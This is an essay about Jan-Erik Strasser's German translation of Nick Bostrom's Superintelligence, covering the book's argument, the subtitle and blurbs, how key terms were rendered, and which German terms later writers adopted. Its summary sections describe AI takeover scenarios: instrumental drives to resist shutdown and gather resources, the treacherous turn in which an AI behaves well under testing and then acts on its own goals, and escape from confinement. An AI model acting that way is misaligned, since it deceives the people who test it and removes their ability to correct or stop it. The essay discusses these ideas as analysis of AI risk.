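# "Superintelligenz": the German translation of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence and its reception

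## The book and its German edition

*Superintelligenz. Szenarien einer kommenden Revolution* is the German translation of *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The book is about the possibility that machines will one day surpass people in general intelligence, and how hard it would then be for people to control them. Oxford University Press published the English original in 2014, and the Berlin publisher Suhrkamp published Jan-Erik Strasser's translation the same year.

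Bostrom, born in Sweden in 1973, trained in philosophy, physics, computational neuroscience and logic. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he was a professor at Oxford from 2008 to 2024 and directed the university's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. *Superintelligence* became a New York Times bestseller. He had been publishing on superintelligence since 1998. Chapter 7 of the book shares its title, "The superintelligent will", with a journal paper he published in 2012.

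### The argument of the book

Roughly the first nine of the book's fifteen chapters make the case for concern. Bostrom begins by claiming that superintelligence is possible, defining it as an intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, and the definition leaves open whether such an intellect would be conscious. He considers several routes to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, the biological improvement of human brains, brain–computer interfaces, better networks and organisations, and whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and running the resulting model as software. He reasons that having more routes makes it more likely that at least one will lead to superintelligence.

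Some writers argue that because evolution produced human intelligence without aiming at it, engineers will soon manage it too. Bostrom estimates that a computer would need between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second to simulate a billion years of evolving nervous systems within one year. The fastest supercomputer at the time of writing reached about 3.4 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Engineers could skip much of evolution's waste, but he cannot say whether that would save five orders of magnitude or twenty-five. He also notes a selection effect, since anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves necessarily lives on a planet where it did, however rare such planets are. He concludes that evolutionary arguments are no use for estimating how hard it is to engineer intelligence or how long it will take. His confidence rests more on the brain itself, a working example that researchers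 can study and partly copy.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines improving machines. The idea goes back to a 1965 passage by the mathematician I. J. Good, which Scientific American quotes in *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design even better machines. Bostrom's version of the process starts with a seed AI, an AI able to improve its own design, and each version designs a cleverer one. The speed depends on the design effort applied to the system divided by the system's resistance to improvement, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance. Progress accelerates if effort grows as the system gets better at design and recalcitrance does not grow to match. In an earlier essay, also called *Superintelligence* (2009),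 he imagined the final stretch taking weeks or even hours. The first project to go through an intelligence explosion might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody else could stop it.

Bostrom argues that such a lead could be harmful because great intelligence does not guarantee good intentions. His orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to another goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), from the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, points out that Bostrom never seems to define this distinction in the book, although his replies to objections depend on the possibility of stable, overriding final goals.

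Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence narrows the range of behaviour that orthogonality alone would allow a superintelligence. It holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, namely preserving themselves, keeping their goals unchanged, improving their own cognition, perfecting technology and acquiring resources. Even an AI with a trivial goal would therefore have reasons to resist being switched off and to gather materials that people also need.

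*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's argument from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, uses three premises to conclude that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion. The premises are orthogonality, instrumental convergence, and the claim that the system would have the cognitive and physical means to take control of the earth's resources. Rejecting any one of them blocks this version of the argument. For example, someone who doubts that intelligence translates so easily into physical power can accept everything Bostrom writes about goals and still not expect a takeover.

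Bostrom argues that testing a system before release may not reveal that it is dangerous, because of the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and acts on its own goals once it is strong enough. His illustration, reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, begins with driverless vehicles and military drones that have fewer accidents as they become smarter. The public concludes that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a seed AI in an isolated environment, see only good behaviour, and let it out.

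An AI can make the treacherous turn without planning it far in advance. Suppose its final goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful and pleasant, and it gets better at this as its abilities grow. At some point it becomes clever enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. If it is still too weak to get away with this, it may hide the idea for a while. Bostrom therefore thinks good test results can mislead, because a safe system and a dangerous one could both produce them.

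The remaining question is how to control what a superintelligence would do, which Bostrom calls the control problem. He divides the possible solutions into capability control, which limits what the system can do, for example by confining it or installing tripwires that shut it down, and motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do. In KIT's reading, only motivation selection has a chance of preventing the takeover, since a superintelligence would probably find ways around its confinement that its makers had not foreseen. In the preface, Bostrom adds that there would probably be only one attempt, because an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. He opens the book with a fable on the same point, in which a flock of sparrows sets off to find an owl's egg, hoping for a helpful servant, and leaves the question of how to tame an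 owl for later.

### One translation, two dates

The imprint of the German e-book is dated 2014 and names Strasser as translator. Suhrkamp later issued a special academic edition (*Wissenschaftliche Sonderausgabe*), with a first printing in 2016 and a fourth in 2020. This edition, the most recent one documented, gives the copyright year as 2014 for the German text and 2016 for the edition itself.

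This explains why German writers cite the book under two dates. Rosengrün (2020) refers to "*Superintelligenz* (2016)" in a review for the *Zeitschrift für philosophische Literatur* of *Die Zukunft der Menschheit*, a collection of six Bostrom essays that Suhrkamp published in 2018, again in Strasser's translation. Suhrkamp's author's note in the collection also gives the later date, listing *Superintelligenz* as Bostrom's most recent book, with the year 2016. A reader who knows only that date could easily conclude, wrongly, that the translation came out two years after the original.

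The 2016 date of the German special edition does not indicate a revised text. Its contents list has the same preface and chapter titles as the 2014 e-book. It shows no afterword, whereas Oxford's English paperback of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2016) added one on recent developments in the field. Someone who quotes the "2016" *Superintelligenz* is very likely quoting Bostrom's views as they stood in 2014.

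### The subtitle

The English subtitle roughly follows the book's contents, with paths in chapter 2, dangers in chapter 8 and strategy in chapter 14. "Wege, Gefahren, Strategien" would have been an easy German equivalent, and the Swedish publisher Fri Tanke chose a literal translation for *Superintelligens*, "Vägar, faror, strategier". The German subtitle means "scenarios of a coming revolution" and leaves out both the dangers and the strategies.

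"Revolution" has some basis in the text, since Bostrom writes in chapter 1 of a possible "machine intelligence revolution". "Kommend" (coming) is harder to reconcile with the book. Bostrom states in the preface that it is "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough in artificial intelligence is near, or that anyone can predict its date precisely. Strasser translates this disclaimer in full, so German readers meet it a few pages after the title. The first chapter of the translation also mentions the popular idea of a "kommende technologische Singularität" (coming technological singularity), but Bostrom then drops the word "singularity" because people have used it in too many senses and it has picked up utopian overtones.

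The subtitle and the preface conflict less than they first appear to. "Kommend" (coming) implies that something will arrive but leaves the date open, and Bostrom does not claim in the preface to know the date. Chapter 2 of the German text opens with the statement that machines will be superintelligent "eines Tages" (one day). Someone browsing in a bookshop will probably still take the subtitle to mean "soon", and nothing on the title page corrects that impression.

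The German preface is a little firmer than the English one. Where Bostrom writes that the event "seems somewhat likely" to happen this century, Strasser has "Es sieht so aus, als ob es irgendwann in diesem Jahrhundert geschehen wird" (it looks as if it will happen at some point in this century). Bostrom then concedes in both versions that nobody can be sure. He calls the challenge "quite possibly" the most important humanity has ever faced, while Strasser's translation calls it "wahrscheinlich" (probably) the greatest. These shifts are small, and a translator could make them for readability without wanting to raise alarm. They matter somewhat more than usual because Bostrom tells his readers, in both languages, that he placed each qualifier deliberately.

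Neither Suhrkamp nor Strasser is known to have explained the subtitle or the translation, and the German edition's table of contents lists no translator's note. It is therefore unknown who chose the subtitle, and any explanation of the choice, whether sales or style, is a guess.

### How Suhrkamp presented the book

Suhrkamp's blurb exists in at least two versions. In the 2014 e-book version, Suhrkamp says that a superintelligence would create control problems that make coping with climate change look like "ein Klacks", a trifle. It then asks whether this is "Zukunftsmusik" (literally "music of the future", a German idiom for things still far off) or science fiction. It attributes to Bostrom the answer that this is music of the future that may be heard "binnen eines Menschenalters", within a human lifetime.

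Both passages were gone by the fourth printing of the special edition. In the newer blurb, the problems of control are "riesig" (huge), with no estimate of when they might arise. Suhrkamp also made one small change in the other direction, adding "derzeit" (at present) to the statement that laboratories are working feverishly on artificial intelligence. The publisher has not explained the changes. The comparison with climate change was the claim in the old blurb most open to criticism. The preface contains no such comparison, although Bostrom's talk of humanity's most daunting challenge does imply a ranking of some kind.

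The lifetime estimate had better support. Bostrom reports surveys in which experts said when they expected human-level machine intelligence, meaning an AI able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The combined median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. He warns that the samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative, and he thinks the experts gave too little weight to a late arrival. The respondents put the chance of moving from human level to superintelligence at 10% within two years and 75% within thirty, but Bostrom considers a quick transition more likely than most of them did. "Perhaps within a lifetime" is a fair summary of these figures if it is read as an uncertain estimate.

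Both versions of the blurb end with the same appeal for people to act collectively "bevor der Geist aus der Flasche gelassen ist – also jetzt!" (before the genie is out of the bottle, which means now). Suhrkamp calls this the book's "eminently political message". Oxford's description of *Superintelligence* focuses instead on engineering questions about whether people could construct a seed AI and set up the initial conditions so that an intelligence explosion would be survivable. It then lists technical topics such as boxing methods, tripwires and whole brain emulation, and closes by praising the book as a rethinking of "the essential task of our time".

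Bostrom's account of his aims is closer to Oxford's version. In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, he says one aim was to draw attention to the idea that success in AI research could be the most important event in human history and could carry an existential risk. Another was to make enough progress on the problem that people could see specific research projects to take up. But Suhrkamp's appeal also has a basis in the book. The last two chapters deal with races between rival projects, the benefits of collaboration and what to do, and in the preface Bostrom promises suggestions about what people ought to do "now" to lower the chance of a catastrophe later. By "now" he meant that preparation should start early because the control problem looked hard and might take a long time to solve, which holds even if the machines are decades away.

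## How the translation renders Bostrom's terms

Strasser translated most of Bostrom's central terms word for word, and they mean much the same in German. Most of the changes are in the everyday words around them, such as "default" and "agent", and in the qualifiers that show how sure Bostrom is. The openly published excerpts contain the fable, the preface, chapter 1, part of chapter 2 and all the chapter titles. For a few terms from later chapters, the only evidence is indirect. *AI Box* (Rein 2017), a report for a student seminar at Heidelberg University, discusses Bostrom's argument in German and cites Strasser's translation, but without page numbers.

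| English | German | Literal sense | Where found |
|---|---|---|---|
| control problem | Kontrollproblem | control problem | fable, preface, title of ch. 9 |
| intelligence explosion | Intelligenzexplosion | intelligence explosion | preface, ch. 1, title of ch. 4 |
| seed AI | Saat-KI | seed AI | ch. 2 |
| recursive self-improvement | rekursive Selbstverbesserung | recursive self-improvement | ch. 2 |
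| decisive strategic advantage | der entscheidende strategische Vorteil | the decisive (or crucial) strategic advantage | title of ch. 5 |
| whole brain emulation | Gehirnemulation | brain emulation | ch. 2 |
| human-level AI | starke KI | strong AI | ch. 2 |
| AI winter | KI-Eiszeit | AI ice age | ch. 1 |
| agent | Akteur | actor, player | preface, ch. 1 |
| Is the default outcome doom? | Sind wir dem Untergang geweiht? | Are we doomed? | title of ch. 8 |
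| genies | Flaschengeister | spirits in bottles | title of ch. 10 |
| genies | Genies | geniuses | publisher's blurb |
| Acquiring values | Der Erwerb von Werten | The acquisition of values | title of ch. 12 |
| Crunch time | Die heiße Phase | The hot phase | title of ch. 15 |
| final goal | Endziel | final goal | Rein only |
| perverse instantiation | perverse Instantiierung | perverse instantiation | Rein only |
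| infrastructure profusion | Ressourcenvergeudung | waste of resources | Rein only |
| capability control | Fähigkeitskontrolle, Fähigkeitenkontrolle | control of abilities | Rein only |
| motivation selection | Motivationskontrolle | control of motivation | Rein only |

### The near-literal terms

In chapter 2 Bostrom introduces the seed AI by comparing it with the "Kind-Maschine" (child machine), Alan Turing's 1950 idea of building a program like a child's mind and then educating it. A child machine would add content to a fairly fixed architecture, whereas a seed AI could improve the architecture itself, at first largely by trial and error or with its programmers' help, and later by understanding its own workings well enough to devise new algorithms. The German "Saat" means both seed for sowing and the young crop, which suits a system that starts small and grows. "Rekursive Selbstverbesserung",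 the loop in which each version designs a cleverer one, exactly matches the English "recursive self-improvement".

The translation also keeps the explosion metaphor. In Strasser's version, Bostrom hopes that people will have the skills to survive "die Detonation", and Oxford's description of Bostrom also uses "a controlled detonation". By "decisive", Bostrom means a lead that settles the matter. "Entscheidend" is a little looser, since Germans also use it for things that are merely very important. The definite article in the German chapter title helps convey the stricter meaning because it suggests the one advantage that decides everything.

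Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains "of interest", but Strasser omits this qualifier and writes "in nahezu allen Bereichen" (in almost all domains). Read strictly, the German definition is more demanding because it also counts domains of no interest, though none of Bostrom's main arguments depends on the difference. Suhrkamp's 2014 blurb was closer to the English, with "wichtigen Gebieten" (important fields), but the 2020 printing's blurb omits "wichtigen".

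### Control and "Kontrolle"

German "Kontrolle" can mean mastery, as in "unter Kontrolle" (under control), but it is also the everyday word for a check or inspection, as in "Passkontrolle" (passport check). A German reader could therefore take "Kontrollproblem" to mean the problem of monitoring a superintelligence. The preface's explanation, "wie können wir kontrollieren, was die Superintelligenz tun würde?" (how can we control what the superintelligence would do?), does not rule this out, because "kontrollieren, was jemand tut" is an ordinary way to describe checking up on somebody.

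The difference matters for Bostrom's argument because people could monitor a weak AI perfectly and still see nothing wrong before a treacherous turn. His problem is how to control what the system does, and monitoring it is at best one part of that.

"Kontrolle" first appears in the fable, where the context makes its meaning clearer to anyone who reads the book in order. Bostrom's few cautious sparrows try to work out how to "zähmen" or "bändigen" (tame or subdue) an owl before the others come back with an egg, and Strasser calls this task the "Kontrollproblem". I. J. Good's 1965 passage, which Bostrom quotes in chapter 1, ends with "unter Kontrolle hält" (keeps under control), where the word can only mean mastery.

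The 2014 and 2020 versions of Suhrkamp's blurb both use "Kontroll- und Steuerungsprobleme". "Steuerung" means steering, or control in the engineer's sense, so the pair covers more of the meaning of "control" than "Kontrolle" does alone. An English summary of Bostrom uses only the one word, describing a superintelligence as "possibly beyond our control". Suhrkamp may have added "Steuerung" to prevent a misunderstanding, or because the two nouns sound natural together. Strasser uses both words for robots in chapter 1, "Steuerung" for the early robot Shakey and "Kontrollieren" for robots in natural surroundings.

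### Where the meaning shifts

The clearest loss of meaning is in the title of chapter 8, "Is the default outcome doom?" A default outcome is what happens if nobody acts to prevent it, so doom could still be avoided even if the answer is yes. The German title, "Sind wir dem Untergang geweiht?" (literally "Are we consecrated to doom?"), leaves much less room for that because it suggests a fate already settled. If the answer to the German question were yes, there would be little point in discussing the control problem, the subject of the next chapter.

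In KIT's reconstruction of the argument, Gregor Betz italicised "default" in stating the book's main thesis. The emphasis is justified because Bostrom's claim is about what to expect without countermeasures, and much of the rest of the book is about countermeasures. German has no everyday noun for "default" outside computing, which may be why Strasser dropped it. The Swedish chapter title keeps it, as "standardutfallet" (the default outcome). In the preface, Bostrom calls the habit of ignoring superintelligence "the default view", and Strasser's "der üblichen Ansicht" (the usual view) works well there.

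"Starke KI" (strong AI) is more likely to mislead philosophers than other readers. The term first appears in chapter 1, in a quotation from the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who complains that his colleagues have retreated to "weak AI", which only supports human thinking, because they want to look respectable. In chapter 2, Strasser translates Bostrom's "human-level AI" as "eine starke KI (also eine KI auf menschlichem Niveau)" (a strong AI, that is, an AI at human level), and after that he uses "starke KI" without the explanation. He also uses it for "artificial general intelligence" in the passage where Bostrom suggests that every attempt to build one might fail until the last missing component sets off the loop of self-improvement.

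The philosopher John Searle had used "strong AI" since 1980 for a different idea, the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. Bostrom makes no such claim, and his definition of superintelligence leaves open whether it would be conscious. A philosopher who overlooks Strasser's explanation could therefore think Bostrom is defending a view he deliberately sets aside. Strasser also uses "KI auf menschlichem Niveau", which is longer but would have avoided the problem.

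Strasser translates "AI winter" as "KI-Eiszeit" (AI ice age), which changes the image more than the content. An AI winter is a period when funding and confidence collapse, and Bostrom describes two, one from the mid-1970s and one from the late 1980s. An ice age lasts for thousands of years, whereas winters recur and end in spring. Strasser keeps the rest of the seasonal imagery, so his first ice age gives way to "ein neuer Frühling" (a new spring) within about a decade. Readers are unlikely to misunderstand the history, because the translation keeps all the dates.

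Strasser translates "agent" as "Akteur". The German word "Agent" often means a spy, although computer scientists use it in the technical sense, and Rein writes of "autonomen Agenten". "Akteur" doesn't suggest espionage, but it is also the usual word in German politics and journalism for states, companies and other parties with their own interests.

The agent that Bostrom defines in a box in chapter 1 is much more abstract. It starts with a probability for every possible world, higher for simpler worlds. After each observation, it sets the probability of the worlds it rules out to zero and scales up the rest. A utility function gives each world a number for how desirable it is. For each possible action, the agent multiplies each world's value by its probability given that action and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. Bostrom compares the learning to sand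 on a sheet of paper, where each observation clears some areas and their sand moves to the areas that remain.

The box describes an ideal for measuring real systems against. No real computer could achieve it, since even a single screen of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each on or off, has 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible states. "Akteur" may lead readers to imagine somebody with ambitions instead, and the English "agent" carries some of the same risk. In chapter 2, Bostrom warns against this reading in both languages, saying there is no reason to expect a typical AI to be moved by love, hate or pride.

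Strasser sometimes gives the English beside his German, which would let readers notice such shifts. He does so for "whole brain emulation", "human-level machine intelligence", "observation selection theory" and "selection biases", and for "clearly erroneous", the official label for trades cancelled after the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010. These are mostly technical labels without a settled German equivalent, and he goes on using the abbreviation of one, HLMI, in German. He gives no English for "Kontrollproblem", "Saat-KI", "KI-Eiszeit" or "Akteur", so readers who want to look up "Saat-KI" in the English literature have to translate it back.

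### Genies and geniuses

In chapter 10, Bostrom uses "genie" for an AI that carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and "oracle" for one that only answers questions. Strasser translates "genies" in the chapter title as "Flaschengeister" (spirits in bottles), which is correct and vivid. Suhrkamp's blurb instead describes a journey through "die Welt der Orakel und Genies", but "Genies" means "geniuses" in German.

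Oxford's English description also lists oracles and genies together, so somebody probably carried "genies" over without translating it. The mistake is easy to miss because "Genies" means geniuses in German, and geniuses are not out of place in a book about intelligence. The word was still in the blurb of the fourth printing of 2020, although Suhrkamp had revised the text around it. The same blurb ends with the spirit being let out of the bottle, so it already contained the right image. It also has "Gehirnsimulationen" (brain simulations) where the book has "Gehirnemulation". Nobody has identified who wrote the blurb, and the mistake is not evidence about Strasser's translation.

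### How strong the hedges are

Two statements in the preface became firmer in German, including the one about humanity's most daunting challenge. Bostrom calls this challenge "quite possibly" the most daunting and "probably" the last, so he is more confident about the second claim. Strasser translates these hedges as "wahrscheinlich" (probably) and "wohl" (presumably), which removes the difference in confidence. "Daunting" becomes "beängstigend" (frightening), which shifts the emphasis from difficulty to fear.

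The translation keeps some of the other hedges in the preface. The control problem still looks "ziemlich schwierig" (quite difficult), and people still seem to have only one chance. But where Bostrom writes that an unfriendly superintelligence "would" prevent people from replacing it, the German has "wird" (will). His suggestions for increasing "our chances of avoiding" a catastrophe become suggestions for avoiding one.

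The translation mostly preserves the force of Bostrom's paragraph on his own fallibility. "Viele der Argumente in diesem Buch sind vermutlich falsch" fairly renders "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong". Bostrom then lists the qualifiers he has used throughout the text. The English list has eight, from "possibly" to "almost certainly", while the German has only five: "könnte", "dürfte", "müsste", "vielleicht" and "wahrscheinlich". German modal verbs can express degrees of confidence, and "müsste" is fairly strong, but nothing in the list matches "almost certainly". Strasser also softens the admission that the book is likely to be "seriously wrong and misleading". He writes that it probably "contains" serious errors and misleading passages, which could be true of a book that is right overall.

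In the first two chapters, the translation also makes some of Bostrom's tentative wording firmer. Bostrom compares progress in AI to a train that "might not" pause at Humanville Station on its way to superhuman intelligence. In German, the train "wird in Menschendorf nicht anhalten" (will not stop there), although the next clause includes "wahrscheinlich" (probably). Bostrom writes that Go programs "might" beat the human champion in about ten years, and the translation uses "dürften" (probably will). At the start of chapter 2, Bostrom writes that he has "suggested" that machines will one day be superintelligent, which Strasser translates with a word meaning "argued".

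The translation reverses Bostrom's meaning in one sentence of chapter 1. The surveyed experts' combined answers left only a 10% chance that human-level machine intelligence would not arrive by 2075, and Bostrom calls that chance too low. The German omits the "not", so he appears to call "eine zehnprozentige Wahrscheinlichkeit bis zum Jahr 2075" (a ten per cent probability by 2075) too low, as if he expected the machines sooner. The preceding sentence gives his view correctly, and a careful reader can work out the mistake from the table of survey results.

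Most of the other changes are small and could easily come from ordinary translation, since German prose becomes heavy when every English qualifier is kept. But most of them make Bostrom sound surer of himself. The exception is his warnings about the surveys, where Strasser keeps the statements that the samples are small and the opinions unreliable, and the advice against drawing strong conclusions.

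### Terms from the later chapters

Rein's text is useful but imperfect evidence for the wording of the chapters beyond the excerpts. He writes "Saat-KI", as Strasser does, and says he took his examples of "perverse Instantiierung" from the book. In the first, an AI with the "Endziel" (final goal) "Bring uns zum Lächeln!" (make us smile) paralyses people's facial muscles into a permanent grin. If its makers forbid it to act directly on the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. The examples follow Bostrom's English closely enough to suggest that Rein copied them from the German edition. EA Forum's *Perverse instantiation* defines the term as an AI satisfying its goals in ways contrary to its programmers' intentions, and the German term keeps both the meaning and the awkwardness of the English.

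If "Ressourcenvergeudung" is Strasser's word, it is a larger change. Bostrom's "infrastructure profusion" describes an AI that turns more and more of its surroundings into equipment for reaching its goal. Rein gives the example of a system set to check the Riemann hypothesis that rearranges all available matter, down to single atoms, into one huge computer. "Profusion" refers to the excess of machinery, but "Vergeudung" (waste) adds a human judgement, since nothing is wasted by the system's own standard. The German is easier to understand, but it could make the problem sound like inefficiency.

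Rein's words for the two kinds of control are weaker evidence of Strasser's wording. He switches between "Fähigkeitskontrolle" and "Fähigkeitenkontrolle", and at most one is likely to be Strasser's standard term. His "Motivationskontrolle" does not match Bostrom's "motivation selection". He also cites an English paper on oracle AI by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, so he may have translated some of the vocabulary himself.

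No confirmed German rendering of "treacherous turn" has been found. A translator would have to decide how much deceit the term should imply, because Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI need not be hiding its intentions in order to survive. It might not mind being shut down if it expects its programmers to replace it with a system that has similar goals. It might even malfunction in a way that reassures them, so that they trust its successor more. A German word for betrayal would suit an AI that plays along and then strikes, but would fit less well for one that sincerely tries to please its sponsor until it discovers a better method.

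Strasser's renderings of "mind crime" (harm to conscious minds that an AI simulates inside itself), "value loading" (getting human values into an AI), "orthogonality thesis" and "instrumental convergence" are also unconfirmed, although later German writers use "Orthogonalitätsthese" and "instrumentelle Konvergenz" for the last two. Bostrom had already set out both theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His website lists a Portuguese translation of that paper but no German one that Strasser could have followed.

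All of the missing terms could be checked quickly in the printed German edition. In the 2020 printing, chapter 7, on the two theses, begins on page 149. Chapter 8, which should contain the treacherous turn, perverse instantiation, infrastructure profusion and mind crime, runs from page 164 to 180. Chapter 9, on the methods of control, begins on page 181, and chapter 12, on values, on page 260. The index begins on page 469 and a detailed table of contents on page 477. Several of the missing terms are section headings in the English book, so the table of contents should give their German equivalents.

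## Which German terms later writers adopted

Strasser's vocabulary spread unevenly. In 2026 German journalists and campaigners could write "Superintelligenz" without mentioning Bostrom, while the known examples of "Saat-KI" and "Orthogonalitätsthese" come from student work about his book. This is based on about a dozen texts from 2017 to 2026, which show that a term was in use at a certain date and what the writer meant by it, but not how common it was. Students writing about Bostrom will also use his terms more than other Germans do.

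### The word "Superintelligenz"

There is no good reason to credit the translation with coining "Superintelligenz". The compound joins two parts that any German reader knows, and the book treats it as self-explanatory. In the preface, Bostrom imagines artificial brains that surpass the human one and calls them "diese neue Art von Superintelligenz" (this new kind of superintelligence). He formally defines the term only in chapter 2.

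The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil were predicting machines cleverer than people long before 2014, and their books were also published in German. It has not yet been checked whether their translators used "Superintelligenz", so the word's first German use for a machine is still undated. The newspaper collections of the DWDS, a dictionary project at the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences, might also contain early uses, and could show whether the word became more frequent after Bostrom's book appeared in German.

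Strasser translated I. J. Good's 1965 term "ultraintelligent machine" as "ultraintelligente Maschine", keeping it separate from "Superintelligenz". Good meant only machines, whereas Bostrom's superintelligence could also be an improved human brain or a well-organised network, so using one German word for both would have blurred the difference.

The physicist Max Tegmark (2017) quotes the same passage from Good in *Leben 3.0*, and his German translator, Hubert Mania, also chose "ultraintelligente Maschine". The two translations start quite differently, but from "die letzte Erfindung" (the last invention) onward they differ only in the final word, where Strasser has "hält" and Mania "behält", both meaning "keeps". Both use "fügsam" for "docile", although "folgsam" or "gefügig" would have done as well. Mania may have consulted Strasser's version, or both may have known an older one. Good's sentence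 is also plain enough that the two translators could have arrived at nearly the same German independently.

### Strasser's second Bostrom translation

The six essays in *Die Zukunft der Menschheit* (2018) have limited overlap with *Superintelligenz*. Three are about human enhancement and posthuman life, and another is about whether we live in a computer simulation. Where the subjects overlap, Strasser's terms are mostly consistent. He writes "existentielle Risiken" (existential risks) in both books. He also uses "maschinelle" (machine) in both, in "maschinelle Superintelligenz" in 2014 and later in the question of whether machine intelligence will overtake biological intelligence.

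"Untergang" is used less consistently. In the title of chapter 8 of *Superintelligenz*, it translates "doom". In the title essay of the collection, it translates "extinction", the first of four possible futures for humanity, ahead of cyclical collapse, a plateau and posthumanity. "Doom" is the broader idea, because Bostrom's existential catastrophes also include outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose most of what they could have achieved.

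The essay also helps explain a late chapter of *Superintelligenz*. Bostrom states what Strasser calls the "Hypothese der technologischen Vollendung" (hypothesis of technological completion), which holds that if scientific and technological work does not stop altogether, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. In a footnote he compares research to pouring sand into a large box. The sand piles up wherever people pour it, but the whole box fills if they go on long enough. Similarly, the direction of research affects the order of discoveries but not which capabilities people eventually obtain.

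Bostrom calls the same idea a conjecture in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. Strasser may well have used the same German phrase in 2014, but one would have to check the printed book to confirm it. "Hypothese" sounds a little more scientific than "Vermutung", the usual German word for a conjecture.

### Student papers from 2017 to 2020

In university papers, a writer's vocabulary depended heavily on which books the writer had used. Rein, whose Heidelberg report cites Strasser's translation, writes "Saat-KI". Hausner and Jung (2017), in *Superintelligenz – Chance oder Bedrohung*, wrote up a debate from a Heidelberg computer science seminar in the same year. They use many English terms, including "Artificial General Intelligence", "boxed AI", "friendly AI" and "Red Button", and often shorten "Superintelligenz" to "ASI". They also write "rekursive Selbstverbesserung", but they cite Bostrom's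 book by its English title, so they could easily have translated the phrase themselves.

Hausner and Jung's definition also has a different origin. They credit Bostrom with defining a superintelligence as superior to the best human brains in every respect, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Bostrom used almost the same wording in a 1998 paper, but with "practically every field" instead of "every respect". Hausner and Jung may have found it in an article by the American blogger Tim Urban, which quotes the 1998 wording and which they recommend on the different levels of AI. In their paper, a superintelligence must also be many times superior to all of humanity together and beyond human understanding, neither of which Bostrom's definition requires.

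Hausner and Jung also show that the double meaning of "kontrollieren" (to control or to check) matters in practice. One safeguard they describe is a chain of AI systems in which each one "kontrolliert" a slightly more intelligent one, spotting and correcting its malfunctions. Here the verb mostly means supervising, which they compare to students following a proof they could not have found. Later, speaking for the pessimists, they use the verb in Bostrom's sense of mastery when they ask how people are to "kontrollieren" a superintelligence, since nobody can foresee every way it might break out.

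Skrzypczyk's 2018 student paper at Stuttgart Media University, *Künstliche Intelligenz in Grenzen halten*, uses "Superintelligenz" without referring to Bostrom. It takes the idea from a 2016 book on AI by the philosopher Klaus Mainzer. Skrzypczyk defines the technological singularity as the point at which a superintelligence emerges that surpasses people "in allen Kategorien" (in all categories). He thus links superintelligence to "singularity", a word Bostrom had dropped to avoid its utopian overtones.

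Skrzypczyk's bibliography also lists a January 2017 article from the German technology magazine t3n. Its headline calls "Superintelligenz" a "kommende Erfindung" (coming invention) that could mean the end of humanity. By then a journalist could evidently use the word in a headline and expect readers to understand it.

A 2020 philosophy bachelor's thesis on Bostrom's theory makes the fullest use of his German vocabulary. Two of its section headings contain "Orthogonalitätsthese" and "Instrumentelle Konvergenz". Its account of an AI takeover begins with a "vorkritische Phase" (pre-critical phase), in which a "Saat-KI" still depends on its makers to correct its mistakes, followed by a phase of "rekursive Selbstverbesserung". The thesis also uses "Superkräfte" (superpowers), the word in Strasser's title for chapter 6, so its terms for orthogonality and instrumental convergence probably come from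 the translation too.

### Later books on AI risk

Mania's translation of Tegmark shares several terms with Strasser's Bostrom, most of them close copies of the English.

| English | Strasser, 2014 | Mania, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| intelligence explosion | Intelligenzexplosion | Intelligenzexplosion |
| recursive self-improvement | rekursive Selbstverbesserung | rekursive Selbstverbesserung |
| multipolar scenarios | multipolare Szenarien | multipolare Szenarien |
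| artificial general intelligence | künstliche allgemeine Intelligenz, starke KI | Allgemeine Künstliche Intelligenz (AKI) |
| agent | Akteur | Agent |

Mania uses "Agent", which he presents as a computer scientist's term, and immediately explains it as something that gathers information through sensors and decides how to respond. This largely removes the risk that readers will think of spies. His "Allgemeine Künstliche Intelligenz" also avoids the association with Searle's "strong AI" that philosophers are likely to make when they read "starke KI".

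Tegmark opens with a story about Prometheus, a seed AI in all but name. It is well below human level at many things, such as social skills, but specialises in programming AI. Its developers start it one morning, and it redesigns itself repeatedly, reaching version 10.0 by dusk. Mania calls this a "rekursives Selbstverbesserungssystem" (recursive self-improvement system), not a "Saat-KI". This probably reflects Tegmark's wording more than any German resistance to "Saat-KI", since translators normally follow the author's terms.

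One of Tegmark's section headings, "Friendly AI: Aligning Goals", is "Freundliche KI: Ziele abstimmen" in German. This is an early attempt to translate "align". "Alignment" is now the usual English name for the task of making an AI pursue what people want. "Abstimmen" means to coordinate or tune, and Germans use it when colleagues agree on their plans. It suggests that both sides adjust, whereas alignment is supposed to fit the AI's goals to people's.

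Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* would be a better test of whether later writers adopted "Kontrollproblem", because its English subtitle includes "the problem of control". The German edition's translation of that phrase is unconfirmed.

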